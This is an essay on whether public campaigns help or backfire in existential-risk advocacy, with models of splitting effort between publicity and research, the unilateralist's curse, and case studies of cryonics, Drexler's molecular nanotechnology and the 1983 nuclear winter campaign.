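# Publicity and research in existential-risk advocacy, and whether public campaigns backfire

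## The choice between research and publicity, and how a campaign can backfire

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Loosely connected charities, institutes and campaign groups work to reduce such risks. Some of their work is research, which produces papers, analyses and technical results that specialists can check, and some is publicity, which aims to change what the public, the press or politicians think. Advocacy is broader and includes publicity, lobbying, organising and election spending aimed at particular decisions.

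Reducing existential risk takes both knowledge and political action. A government can hardly regulate a danger that nobody understands, and a finding that stays in a journal will not stop anyone from building a weapon. But specialists who go on television have less time for research, and for a long time the groups working on these risks had little money to hire more people.

Money for AI safety has recently become less scarce. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reports commitments to AI safety of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion for 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of donors whose figures are often best guesses, lists five others that each expect to give $60 million or more this year. More may follow, as the seven co-founders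 of the AI company Anthropic say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock-market debut (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), though it is unclear how much of that will go to work on existential risk. The field is now limited more by a shortage of people than by money. Coefficient Giving says its own staff time is the main thing holding it back, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

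### Dividing a budget of ten units

Suppose a group has 10 units of effort to divide between publicity and research. Each unit of publicity produces one unit of attention, and each unit of research produces one unit of credibility. If the group's effect is attention multiplied by credibility, an even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, while 9 units of publicity and 1 of research give only 9. With *a* units going to publicity, the effect is *a*(10 − *a*), which peaks at *a* = 5 and falls to zero if the group puts all its effort into either activity.

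If the effects of publicity and research add, the best split is quite different. Suppose a unit of publicity contributes 3 to the outcome, however much the group spends on research, and a unit of research contributes 2. The group should then put all ten units into publicity, for a total of 30, because each unit it shifts to research lowers the total by 1.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015) presents a related model that bears on whether addition or multiplication is nearer the truth. It places each person on two scales, awareness of a movement and inclination towards it. *Movement building*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry that draws on the model, treats both as limiting factors, since a potential member has to know what the movement is and also want to join. That is much closer to multiplication than to addition. The entry also notes that some movements get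 attention by generating controversy, which raises awareness but lowers inclination. The toy budget leaves out this possibility that publicity reduces credibility as well as failing to add to it.

Cotton-Barratt lists several conditions under which attention should still come first, such as when nearly everyone who learns enough about the movement will join it, or when people's inclination toward it is very hard to change. He advises more care about controversy where the work will need political consensus, as it does for most groups that want laws or treaties. He also expects direct work to persuade people, because it shows that something useful can be done about the problem. His numerical estimates deserve less weight because, he says, they were "basically pulled out of my head". In a later foreword, Cotton-Barratt (2017) added that some problems may need only quite a small community, in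 which case further attention stops adding value early on.

However, a group can also gain credibility by citing other people's papers. If this outside research adds 4 units of credibility, the group's effect becomes *a* × (10 − *a* + 4), and the best split moves from 5 and 5 to 7 and 3.

| Publicity | Research | Effect on its own | Effect with 4 borrowed units of credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
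| 5 | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 | 49 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 45 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

If the group can borrow 10 units of research from others, it should do none of its own. This is a respectable division of labour, so we can't conclude much from a campaign group's short publication list alone. But if every group did this, there would be no research to borrow. Some people have to keep doing research and tolerate how campaigners use it.

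### What counts as backfire

A campaign backfires when it leaves its goal further off than it would have been without the campaign (the counterfactual), regardless of what the campaigners hoped for. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours applies much the same test in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, using the example of a first-year medical student who gives first aid to an injured pedestrian. The student appears to help, but a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees someone in charge and doesn't call, so the patient misses out on a proper doctor.

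Hostility is a poor guide to whether a campaign has backfired. A campaign can change a law despite being mocked in newspapers, or do damage even though everybody applauds it. Wasting resources is also different from backfiring. 80,000 Hours counts it as a harm when a project takes money and staff that would have gone somewhere better. That is a fair complaint, but a campaign that advanced its goal a little did not backfire in the strict sense, even if the same resources would have achieved more in research.

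A campaign can backfire in at least five ways. One is by keeping specialists away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Information Hazards* (2011) that some topics attract crackpots, and that able researchers may avoid them to protect their reputations, or write in heavy formalism that crackpots find hard to mimic. Visible but mediocre work can have a similar effect. 80,000 Hours points out that people judge a field by its typical product, so five good papers can look more impressive alone than beside ten weak ones, and a promising student may read one of the weak ones first. Critics made a similar charge against the Singularity Institute, an early AI-risk group with a high profile and few papers.

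A public prediction can also fail and discredit the cause. Bigger and better-known failures do more damage, and journalists keep drawing on old coverage for years. Warnings about existential risk can look like failed predictions even when they aren't. Someone who gives disaster a 10% chance is not refuted when nothing happens, but the headline may well have left out the 10%. And if a warning leads to precautions that work, the result looks just like a false alarm.

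Attention may also draw people into building the dangerous technology. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk of pointing at a potent idea, even one already in print. An adversary has many options to search through, and a public debate about the most harmful ones shortens the search. People without malice could be drawn in too, since investors and engineers who hear that a technology may be powerful enough to end the world also learn that it may be powerful. But Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often makes things worse, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He was still inclined to believe that investigating existential risks reduces them on balance.

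A campaign can also backfire by polarising an issue, which means making opinion on it follow party or ideology. This can set a cause back even when overall support rises. Suppose two parties are equally large and half of each party's supporters favour a safety law. If a campaign moves support to 80% in one party and 30% in the other, overall support rises from 50% to 55%. But if the law needs votes from both parties, it is probably further from passing than before.

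Finally, extreme acts may damage the reputation of moderates. Sociologists call the influence of extremists on moderates the radical flank effect, and it can be good (the extremists make the moderates look reasonable) or bad. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) report six experiments in which participants consistently gave less support to movements that used more extreme protest, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. This held for causes as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion. Observers thought the acts immoral and felt less emotional connection to the movement, and so identified with it less. However, participants were judging the movement that committed the acts, which leaves open whether the blame spreads to a separate, moderate group. That presumably depends on whether the public can tell the two apart. The dilemma arises because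 extreme protest can also help a movement, and Feinberg and colleagues point to earlier research in which it put pressure on institutions and raised awareness.

### A reputation that nobody controls

Several of these routes harm groups that had no say in the campaign. Outsiders sometimes judge a whole field by one group's mistake. 80,000 Hours thinks this danger is greatest in what it calls fragile fields, where people dispute whether the problem is legitimate, success is hard to measure, and opponents can exploit any mistake. It suggests that AI policy may be the riskiest area it recommends.

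A group with good intentions may still run a campaign that harms its cause. Suppose five groups work on the same cause, and one runs a campaign that brings it donations, members and press coverage worth 100 units, but causes all five to lose credibility worth 30 units each. The campaigner gains 70 units overall, while the other four lose 120 between them, so the cause loses 50. The campaign benefits the group running it if it brings in more than 30 units, but benefits the cause only if it brings in more than 150. Each additional group raises that second threshold by 30.

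The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If a careful piece of research sets one group back 100 units and raises the standing of all five groups by 30 each, that group loses 70 overall and the cause gains 50, so quite possibly no group will do the research. A funder who supports many groups has some reason to consider the effect on the whole cause. Manifund reports that the organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives mostly to work on existential risk from AI, have said they do not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

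### The unilateralist's curse

Self-interest drives that example, but groups that care only about the common good can face a similar problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine *N* well-meaning agents, any of whom can take some step alone. Each estimates the value of the step with a random error. If the step is harmful, and each agent has a probability *p* of misjudging it as good, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

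If five groups independently consider a harmful publicity stunt, and each has a 20% chance of misjudging it as good, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The stunt therefore happens 67% of the time. With ten groups, the figure is 89%. This happens even though none of the groups is biased, because the group with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overrated the goods. The clearest historical case in the paper is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so, and it took only one who saw little harm in it.

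The formula assumes that the errors are independent. But groups in a small field often share friends, funders and reading, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The true figure for five groups is probably between 20% and 67%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They discuss three ways to do this.

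- Groups can pool their evidence and argue it out. This takes time, may itself spread sensitive information, and often leaves people disagreeing.
- A group can mark down its own estimate by asking what the step is worth if everyone else who considered it decided against. In a simple version of the model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, an agent acting alone can go ahead on any positive estimate, but one of four should wait for an estimate above 1.
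- A group can keep its opinion and hand over the decision, to an existing institution or to a vote. Their slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought".

Voting works well in their calculations. In the stunt example, a majority vote gives the wrong result only if at least three of the five groups make the mistake, which happens about 6% of the time.

After trouble with its 2026 grant round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund began consulting a panel of nine outside organisations about grants whose net effect is in dispute, though the panel's opinions are not binding. According to Manifund, around 40 people also have budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve faster grants for the same fund. Letting one enthusiast approve a grant speeds up funding, but it also creates the conditions for the unilateralist's curse.

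Deference can silence a correct warning. Suppose the numbers stay the same, but the act is now a true and useful warning, and each of the five groups has a 20% chance of recognizing its value. The public hears the warning 67% of the time if any group may speak alone, but 6% of the time under majority rule.

Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that much of what people now recognise as progress came from mavericks. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among colleagues with the same security clearance. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, that the vote could include outsiders, and that past pressures against dissent may have been so strong that the curse usefully offset them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay from the forum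 LessWrong, argues that those pressures remain, because people still follow the crowd, stay loyal to friends and risk funding and promotion when they dissent, and that a norm of conformity would therefore be "just one more source of drag on progress".

A commenter on the essay suggested "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally" as a compromise. This is sensible advice for a laboratory, but it helps less with publicity, because speaking publicly is itself the action. A group can at least test its argument on critics in private first. How far it should defer to others seems to depend mostly on whether a bad stunt or a missed warning would be harder to undo, and the people involved will often disagree about that too.

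### Evidence that could settle the matter

Experiments come closest to isolating a cause because researchers randomly assign who sees which message, but they mostly record what individuals say shortly afterwards. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an experiment on whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms, and points out that a finding about individual concern doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Surveys before and after an event, with no comparison group, provide weaker evidence than experiments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports one such survey from a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, and people who choose to attend such a talk may not respond as the general public would.

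Opinion trends cover whole countries over years, but many things affect them at once. They also don't separate agreement from salience, which is how important people find an issue compared with others. A majority can agree that AI is dangerous and still vote based on food prices. Trends in donations are a more practical measure. The July 2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors. That counts a little against the assumption that attention brings in resources by itself.

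Most of the evidence is historical, and a history needs a plausible account of what would have happened without the campaign. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction produced hype and investment in AI, and offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the interest and money, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Knowing the order of events, or finding a similar cause or country that had no campaign, helps to decide between such explanations. Letters and interviews in which people name the campaign as their reason for acting are better evidence than a correlation, though some of those people might have done the same thing anyway.

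## Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology: popular books before laboratory results

Cryonics is freezing people soon after legal death in the hope that doctors in the distant future can repair and revive them. Robert Ettinger made the case for it in a popular book, *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). Companies such as Alcor had frozen only about 250 people by the mid-2010s, and nobody has revived a complex organism after the full procedure, according to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*.

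Molecular nanotechnology is the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines, which he named assemblers, that would bond atoms together in chosen positions. Assemblers, which nobody has built, could make almost anything that the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers.

Neither cryonics nor molecular nanotechnology was mainly a campaign about existential risk, though Drexler warned that assemblers could endanger life on Earth. But both had a lot of publicity before they had much research, and the scientists best placed to help them became their opponents. The two fields may therefore be cases where publicity backfired by alienating specialists.

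### Muehlhauser's case studies

Luke Muehlhauser examined cryonics and molecular nanotechnology in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), a study for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He drew candidate cases from the funder's earlier work on the history of philanthropy, colleagues' suggestions, *The Almanac of American Philanthropy* and his own knowledge. He then chose mostly by how closely a case resembled research on risks from advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016, and by whether good sources were available.

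He read or skimmed the histories, took notes and wrote up his impressions. He looked fairly thoroughly at bioethics and more quickly at cryonics, nanotechnology and several political and social movements, and he warns that his impressions of these other cases are even more likely to be mistaken. Much of his evidence comes from one side. Most of what he reports about the cryobiologists' conduct comes from *Cold War* (1991), by the cryonicist Mike Darwin, and for nanotechnology he drew partly on conversations with early advocates.

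Muehlhauser suggests that three things may have slowed both fields.

- Early advocates wrote for a broad audience before they did much technical work. The media attention irritated cryobiologists and chemists, who thought that an idea with no compelling science behind it was getting more notice than their own "real" work. Some also suspected, wrongly, that the attention had brought in a lot of money.
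- Advocates were critical and dismissive of the neighbouring sciences, which were the most natural places to look for recruits and research funding.
- The established scientists then worked to keep the newcomers out. Sociologists call this "boundary work", and Muehlhauser thinks it may have been largely a result of the other two.

He is "very uncertain" whether any of this had much effect on either field's growth. He writes that the doubtful feasibility of the central claims may explain all of it.

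Muehlhauser's study lists popular media among the obvious methods that often work for building an advocacy community, so it isn't a case against publicity in general. The neoliberal economists, one of his success stories, reached a mass audience in 1945 when *Reader's Digest* abridged Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom*, but they also spent decades cultivating academics. Still, people remembered the warning about popular outreach, and critics of the Singularity Institute thought the institute was repeating the pattern.

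### From "Engines of Creation" to the federal programme

Drexler fits the pattern imperfectly, because he published a technical paper first. The historian Patrick McCray recounts in *California Dreamin'* that Drexler set out his ideas in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981. Drexler argued that engineers who learned to design proteins could use them to make molecular devices, then use those devices to make better ones. The paper was theoretical, and he did not follow it with laboratory work.

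He followed it with *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for non-specialists that also covered artificial intelligence, life extension and space travel. That year he and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for nanotechnology.

Drexler also warned in the book that assemblers able to copy themselves, and machines able to think, "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth". C&EN's *Nanotechnology*, a 2003 cover story in *Chemical & Engineering News*, quotes this warning from the chapter "Engines of Destruction". In the scenario that became famous as "grey goo", self-copying assemblers escape and turn everything they can reach into more of themselves. Drexler imagined a replicator that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. After ten hours it would have doubled 36 times, giving about 68 billion. He thought the technology was inevitable, so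 he wanted society to work out safeguards early.

The idea appealed more to programmers than to chemists. In Garfinkel and Drexler (1990), a printed debate in *Whole Earth Review*, the writer Simson Garfinkel described a nanotechnology study group at MIT whose handouts showed gears and bearings made of atoms. Its members were computer scientists, and they assumed that if these designs failed, others would work. Peterson later told McCray that people in Silicon Valley loved the thought of doing with atoms what they already did with bits.

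By 1991 Drexler was prominent enough for *Science* to run a two-page profile of him, *The apostle of nanotechnology* (Amato, 1991). The title suggests a preacher more than a researcher. But Drexler also produced more technical work around this time, finishing an MIT doctorate in 1991 and publishing a long treatise, *Nanosystems*, in 1992. The Association of American Publishers named it the year's best book in computer science, rather than in chemistry or engineering.

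Drexler's relations with his critics got worse. In 1996 *Scientific American* ran a profile that, according to *Narratives for Nanotech* by the anthropologist Chris Toumey (2005), presented Drexler and his followers as comic eccentrics. At one conference, according to MIT Technology Review, Drexler opened his lunchtime speech by citing his mentor's view that rudeness promotes scientific progress, and then harshly attacked his critics. Yet mainstream science had not shut him out completely. More than 120 of the roughly 300 people registered for the conference came from academic or government laboratories, and the National Science Foundation had sponsored a forum there.

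The larger loss came when the federal government began funding nanotechnology. Scientists and officials planned the National Nanotechnology Initiative in the late 1990s, and President Clinton announced it in January 2000. (Muehlhauser dates it to 2003, apparently confusing it with a later law.) McCray finds that the planners largely ignored Drexler's contributions. He says the publicity made Drexler controversial, and the lack of traditional laboratory research made him more so.

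The programme's backers also made grand promises. Toumey quotes predictions in government documents of invisible aircraft, smokeless industry and computers millions of times faster than existing supercomputers. But the backers avoided assemblers and concentrated on materials, medicine and electronics, which could yield products fairly soon. Grand promises evidently didn't deter scientists when the money went to research they thought feasible.

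In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He took the danger of self-replicating machines seriously and suggested giving up some lines of research. Fight Aging!'s *Learning From the Slow Acceptance of Molecular Manufacturing* reproduces a nanotechnology advocate's list of reasons for the field's troubles. The list includes the catchy term "grey goo" and the timing of Joy's article, which appeared just as the initiative was starting. The planners had already passed Drexler over by then, so the article can explain only part of what happened. It may have reinforced his exclusion, because a public frightened of grey goo might have turned against the whole programme.

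Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, was one of the leading campaigners for that national programme. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control a reaction, that there was no room for them at that scale, and that atoms would stick to them.

Drexler and Smalley debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed the atom-gripping fingers Smalley had criticized, and that enzymes and ribosomes already assemble molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out most of the materials Drexler wanted to build, and that pushing molecules together does not make them react as desired. He also accused Drexler of frightening people with grey goo. Because he made both criticisms in the same letters, it is hard to tell whether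 the chemistry or the publicity bothered him more.

Two days after the exchange appeared, President Bush signed a law allocating $3.7 billion to nanotechnology. According to a magazine profile that Muehlhauser quotes, none of it was earmarked for molecular manufacturing. The exchange could not have caused this, because Congress had already passed the bill.

Drexler's publicity may even have helped to raise the money for nanotechnology, though it failed to win funding for his own version of it. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians discussing nanotechnology's industrial potential had his machines in mind and thought they were funding them. It also maintained that no scientific case against him had held up.

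A life-extension advocate writing at Fight Aging! attributes the attacks on Drexler to a struggle over the word "nanotechnology". On this account, once large sums were available, people seeking grants for ordinary nanoscale engineering attacked him because they saw him as a threat to their funding. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) likewise treats the argument with Smalley as part of a political process that settles whose research counts as nanotechnology and who may speak for it. On this view, Drexler had made the word famous but could not stop other researchers from using it, and they wanted him to stop because his reputation affected theirs.

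### What the cryobiologists' bylaw said

Darwin's history of the cryonics dispute is the fullest, and he warns readers that he was one of the war's "generals". Even so, it includes evidence that cryobiologists, who study the effects of low temperatures on living things, were not uniformly hostile in the 1960s. When the Cryonics Society of New York froze its first patient in July 1968, an official telephoned the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe, who gave him friendly practical advice. Rowe later became one of the sternest critics of cryonics. Another cryobiologist, Armand Karow, took the society's money for research on rat hearts and wrote a column for its newsletter.

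Darwin says that by about 1970, colleagues were pressing the cryobiologists on a cryonics advisory board to resign. Karow believed that he lost a place on the editorial board of *Cryobiology* because of his connection to cryonics. In 1981, at a session chairman's invitation, Darwin showed slides of a cryonics procedure to about 15 people at the Society for Cryobiology's annual meeting. A sympathetic cryobiologist told him that this alarmed the society's officers, who asked what would have happened if a reporter had been there.

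In September 1982 the Society for Cryobiology changed its rules so that its board of governors could, by a two-thirds vote, refuse membership to, suspend or expel anyone whose conduct it judged detrimental to the society. Section 2.04 gave as an example "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation", and covered promoting the practice as well as carrying it out. Expulsion was not automatic, because the wording was that the board "may" act, and a member facing it had 14 days' notice and could petition the board. The society's *Bylaws* (1995) still contained the clause, which the society removed in December 2017.

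*Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010), a collection of the documents, records that 46% of about 395 members voted, with 92% of them in favour of the new bylaws and 93% in favour of a policy statement that called freezing a body for later revival "an act of faith, not science". Earlier drafts of the statement put the prospects of revival at "zero" and described freezing for hire as closer to fraud than to faith. The society dropped the accusation of fraud after Darwin threatened to sue.

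### Publicity or disbelief?

Publicity alone probably doesn't explain why cryobiologists turned against cryonics when they did. Ettinger's book came out in 1964, and the freezing of James Bedford, a retired psychology professor, was front-page news in January 1967, but Rowe was still giving advice a year and a half later. Disbelief doesn't explain the timing well either, since most cryobiologists presumably doubted in 1968 that anyone could revive the frozen dead.

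The record of cryonics got much worse in the meantime. *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (Shoffstall, 2016) describes the collapse of the New York society in 1974 and the discovery in 1979 of nine abandoned bodies, thawed and decomposed, in a crypt at Chatsworth, California. The Society for Cryobiology was drafting its policy statement two years later. Any scientific society might have wanted distance from that, even if cryonicists had never written a popular book. But if colleagues were already pressing the advisers to resign by 1970, the scandal can't be the whole explanation.

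The best evidence of motive is a letter that Peter Mazur, a director of the society, wrote to its lawyer in 1986, which Darwin reproduces. Mazur was concerned that the basic approach of cryonics had no scientific validity, that media attention had repercussions for cryobiologists, and that cryonicists charged their clients money. He then sorted the "body-freezers" into categories. Those who kept their sympathies private and otherwise did ordinary cryobiology caused little concern. The hardest cases were people who did adequate scientific work but were publicly linked with cryonics organisations.

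So the board seems to have objected more to public association with cryonics than to private belief in it. In 1985 it also blocked publication of two abstracts by cryonicists. Darwin says the abstracts were about cooling and perfusing dogs and had nothing to do with cryonics. According to the minutes, the board's reason for blocking them was damage to the society.

That is fairly good evidence that reputation mattered separately from the quality of the work. But cryobiologists would hardly have feared the association if they had thought cryonics was sound. Publicity was a problem because it linked their field with a claim they thought was wrong. The two explanations probably depend on each other, so the blame should not be divided between them.

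Some cryobiologists also objected to the goal itself, and better manners or more papers would not have changed their minds. In 1978, Harold Meryman, who later wrote the harshest drafts, called the idea of preserving people by freezing "mischievous in the extreme" and feared its effects on society.

Muehlhauser's point about dismissive advocates looks weaker for cryonics. Darwin says cryonicists answered their critics mildly until the mid-1970s and became aggressive in the 1980s, largely in response to the society's treatment of them. He is not a neutral source, but if he is roughly right, the society's hostility caused some of the cryonicists' rudeness.

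### Ned Seeman's twenty years

In DNA nanotechnology, the laboratory work came first. The field's founder, the chemist Ned Seeman, began trying to build structures from strands of DNA at about the same time as Drexler started his work. Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, describe Seeman as a lone champion who "plugged away for 20 years", finding techniques and making objects that were impressive but not practically useful. By the early 2000s the tools were good enough to make DNA "walkers", which step along a track, and DNA "origami", in which a long strand folds into a chosen shape, and new research groups then joined the field.

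Snodin and Kinniment judge that the field was established in 2001, but that Drexler's programme was "never established". They describe their summaries as speculative and say they are not experts.

Seeman's project was much easier to test than Drexler's. DNA strands already pair up in predictable ways, so researchers could test each step separately, whereas Drexler's plan depended on machines that nobody knew how to make. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Drexler should have gone into a laboratory and kept quiet. Two decades of quiet work on assemblers might have produced nothing, or something very like DNA nanotechnology. Protein design, the less ambitious first step in Drexler's 1981 paper, did become a mainstream field, and David Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work in it.

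Seeman's field also had publicity as it grew. Snodin and Kinniment chose 2001 partly because the National Nanotechnology Initiative had begun, and Drexler may have helped create the enthusiasm behind it. As an example of publicity working well, they cite the prototype burger of laboratory-grown meat that researchers unveiled in 2013, at a public event that Google co-founder Sergey Brin paid for. The event was widely covered, and private investment grew substantially in the following years. However, the researchers already had a prototype to show, and an influential paper had appeared some years earlier.

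Two failures picked in hindsight can't show how often early publicity does harm. Suppose there are 40 speculative fields, 20 publicised early and 20 confined to the laboratory, and 18 in each group fail. Publicity made no difference to the failure rate. But a historian who has heard only of the failures that were once in the newspapers will find 18, all publicised early. To measure the effect of publicity, the historian would also need the 18 quiet failures, which few people remember, and the successes in both groups.

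Muehlhauser's sample has this problem, since he already knew that both fields had grown slowly when he noticed what they had in common. The two fields also aren't fully independent cases. Drexler spoke in favour of cryonics, and cryonicists were counting on molecular machines to repair their patients, so a scientist who scorned one field had a reason to scorn the other.

It is also unclear whether either field would have done better without the publicity. Muehlhauser notes that philanthropists largely kept both going, and some of those donors discovered the fields through the popular books. John Walker, the founder of the software company Autodesk, took up Drexler's cause after reading *Engines of Creation*. Without the book, chemists would probably have been less hostile to Drexler, but he would also have had fewer supporters and less money.

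## Nuclear winter, 1983: a scientific warning launched through the press

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to freeze the land and ruin harvests, even in countries that took no part. Many Americans first read about it in a Sunday newspaper supplement in October 1983. Like Eric Drexler's assemblers, it became famous through popular writing, but in this case a technical paper followed within eight weeks, and governments then paid other scientists to test the hypothesis.

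### The TTAPS model

The idea of nuclear winter came partly from observations of Mars. When the spacecraft Mariner 9 reached the planet in 1971, a dust storm covered it, and the spacecraft's instruments found warm upper air above an unusually cold surface. Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University, and two colleagues at NASA applied the same physics to volcanic dust on Earth. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would start enormous fires and that the smoke could darken the sky at noon, but they did not estimate the effect on temperatures.

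That estimate came from *Nuclear winter* (1983), known as TTAPS after the surnames of Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan. Soot high in the atmosphere absorbs sunlight but lets much of the ground's heat escape to space, so the upper air warms while the surface cools.

*Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, explains the calculation. The scientists chose a war scenario and estimated its smoke by multiplying the area set alight by the flammable material per unit of area, the share of it that burns, and the share that turns into smoke. The baseline war had 10,400 explosions totalling 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it on urban or industrial targets, and produced 225 million tons of smoke. The computer model was one-dimensional, so conditions varied only with altitude. It treated the smoke as a uniform cloud covering the Northern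 Hemisphere from the start of the war.

In the baseline case, land temperatures fell to −23°C after three weeks and took three months to rise back above freezing. Physics Today reported a maximum drop of about 35°C. A much smaller war, with all 100 megatons detonated over cities, still caused two months of temperatures below freezing.

The small war did almost as much damage partly because direct sunlight falls off exponentially as it passes through smoke. The fraction that gets through is about e^(−*τ*), where *τ* is the optical depth, a measure of how much smoke lies overhead. At an optical depth of 4, about 2% gets through. Doubling the smoke can block only that remaining 2%, and halving it still lets through only about 14%.

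The 100-megaton scenario also drew criticism. It involved 1,000 explosions over cities, compared with roughly 2,000 in the baseline, and Reason notes that the scientists assumed twice as much flammable material in the smaller war. In *Nuclear winter*, a sociological study of the dispute, Martin (1988) complains that people often took the scenario to mean 100 bombs on 100 cities. He argues that a militarily realistic use of 100 megatons would burn far fewer cities and probably cause little cooling.

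The same formula shows a weakness in the model's assumption of a uniform cloud. If smoke with a depth of 4 gathers over half the sky, its depth there doubles to 8 and the other half is clear. About 50% of the sunlight then reaches the ground, instead of 2%. Real smoke would start out patchy, so the model probably exaggerated the darkness of the first weeks. It also left out the warmth that winds would carry inland from the oceans, although the paper mentioned this.

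### "Parade" before "Science"

The scientists had their result checked before taking it to the newspapers. In 1982, groups worried about nuclear war proposed a public conference. According to Shortform's *Nuclear Winter Theory and Merchants of Doubt*, a summary of a well-known history of scientific disputes, the scientists agreed on condition that the paper first pass review at a workshop and that biologists also examine it.

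Almost 100 scientists took part in the workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 22–26 April 1983. The workshop seems to have been substantive. According to Martin, the atmospheric scientist Michael MacCracken recalled that, after receiving comments on a draft, the group corrected a factor-of-two error in the density of the smoke. They also cut the baseline war from 10,000 megatons to 5,000. The two changes cancelled out, so the predicted consequences stayed the same.

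The conference organisers hired the public-relations firm Porter Novelli that same month, so they were already preparing the publicity by the time the reviewers met. According to Powell's (2023) master's thesis on the media campaign, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, the firm promoted the conference, recruited artists to picture a nuclear winter and set up a satellite link with Soviet scientists. Its chairman told a science writers' newsletter that the campaign cost $100,000, according to *Reason*. He thought the American invasion of Grenada had helped, because reporters who could not get near the fighting needed something else to write about.

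On 30 October, *Parade*, a newspaper supplement with a circulation of about 30 million, published Sagan (1983), *Nuclear Winter*. Sagan gave the baseline temperature as −25°C, wrote of "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species", and said that more than 100 scientists had scrutinised the results. He admitted that the team might have left something important out, but added that unknown effects were as likely to make things worse. A box invited readers to write to the American and Soviet leaders.

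The Washington conference opened the next day. The paper came out in *Science* on 23 December, alongside a companion paper by biologists. Sagan had submitted it after the April workshop, and he described it as "in press" in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), his policy article for *Foreign Affairs*. Powell's claim that the team avoided the normal channels of scientific review goes too far. But because the publicity came first, outside scientists had no published paper to check during the weeks when the story was biggest.

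The cost of the publicity is harder to compare with the cost of the research. Critics alleged that video and advertising took more money than the science in the 1984 fiscal year. This may be true of the organisers' own budget, but others paid for most of the science. The historian Lawrence Badash (2009), writing about his book *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, says that the Department of Defense funded much of the research, "quietly and with integrity".

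Sagan's fame also seems to have protected the work. Three of the five authors had worked on the problem at NASA's Ames Research Center, where officials feared the Reagan administration and told scientists not to talk about nuclear war. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* recounts that when the centre's director raised objections, Pollack called Sagan, who talked the director out of them.

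### Nuclear autumn

The *Foreign Affairs* article opened by observing that "apocalyptic predictions require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence". Sagan then used the prediction of nuclear winter to argue for cutting the world's arsenals below a threshold somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads, when the two superpowers had close to 50,000. A sharp threshold gave arms control negotiators a convenient target, but later researchers discounted or qualified it.

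Martin thinks the *Science* papers pushed readers towards the worst case. The biologists based their argument on a 10,000-megaton war, twice the TTAPS baseline, and raised human extinction in their summary and conclusion without discussing it in the body of the paper. His counterexample is Tasmania, a southern island with hydroelectric power, a modest population and many sheep. The biologists did not explain how everyone there would die. Martin is just as hard on the critics, who built no models of their own and mostly pointed to uncertainties.

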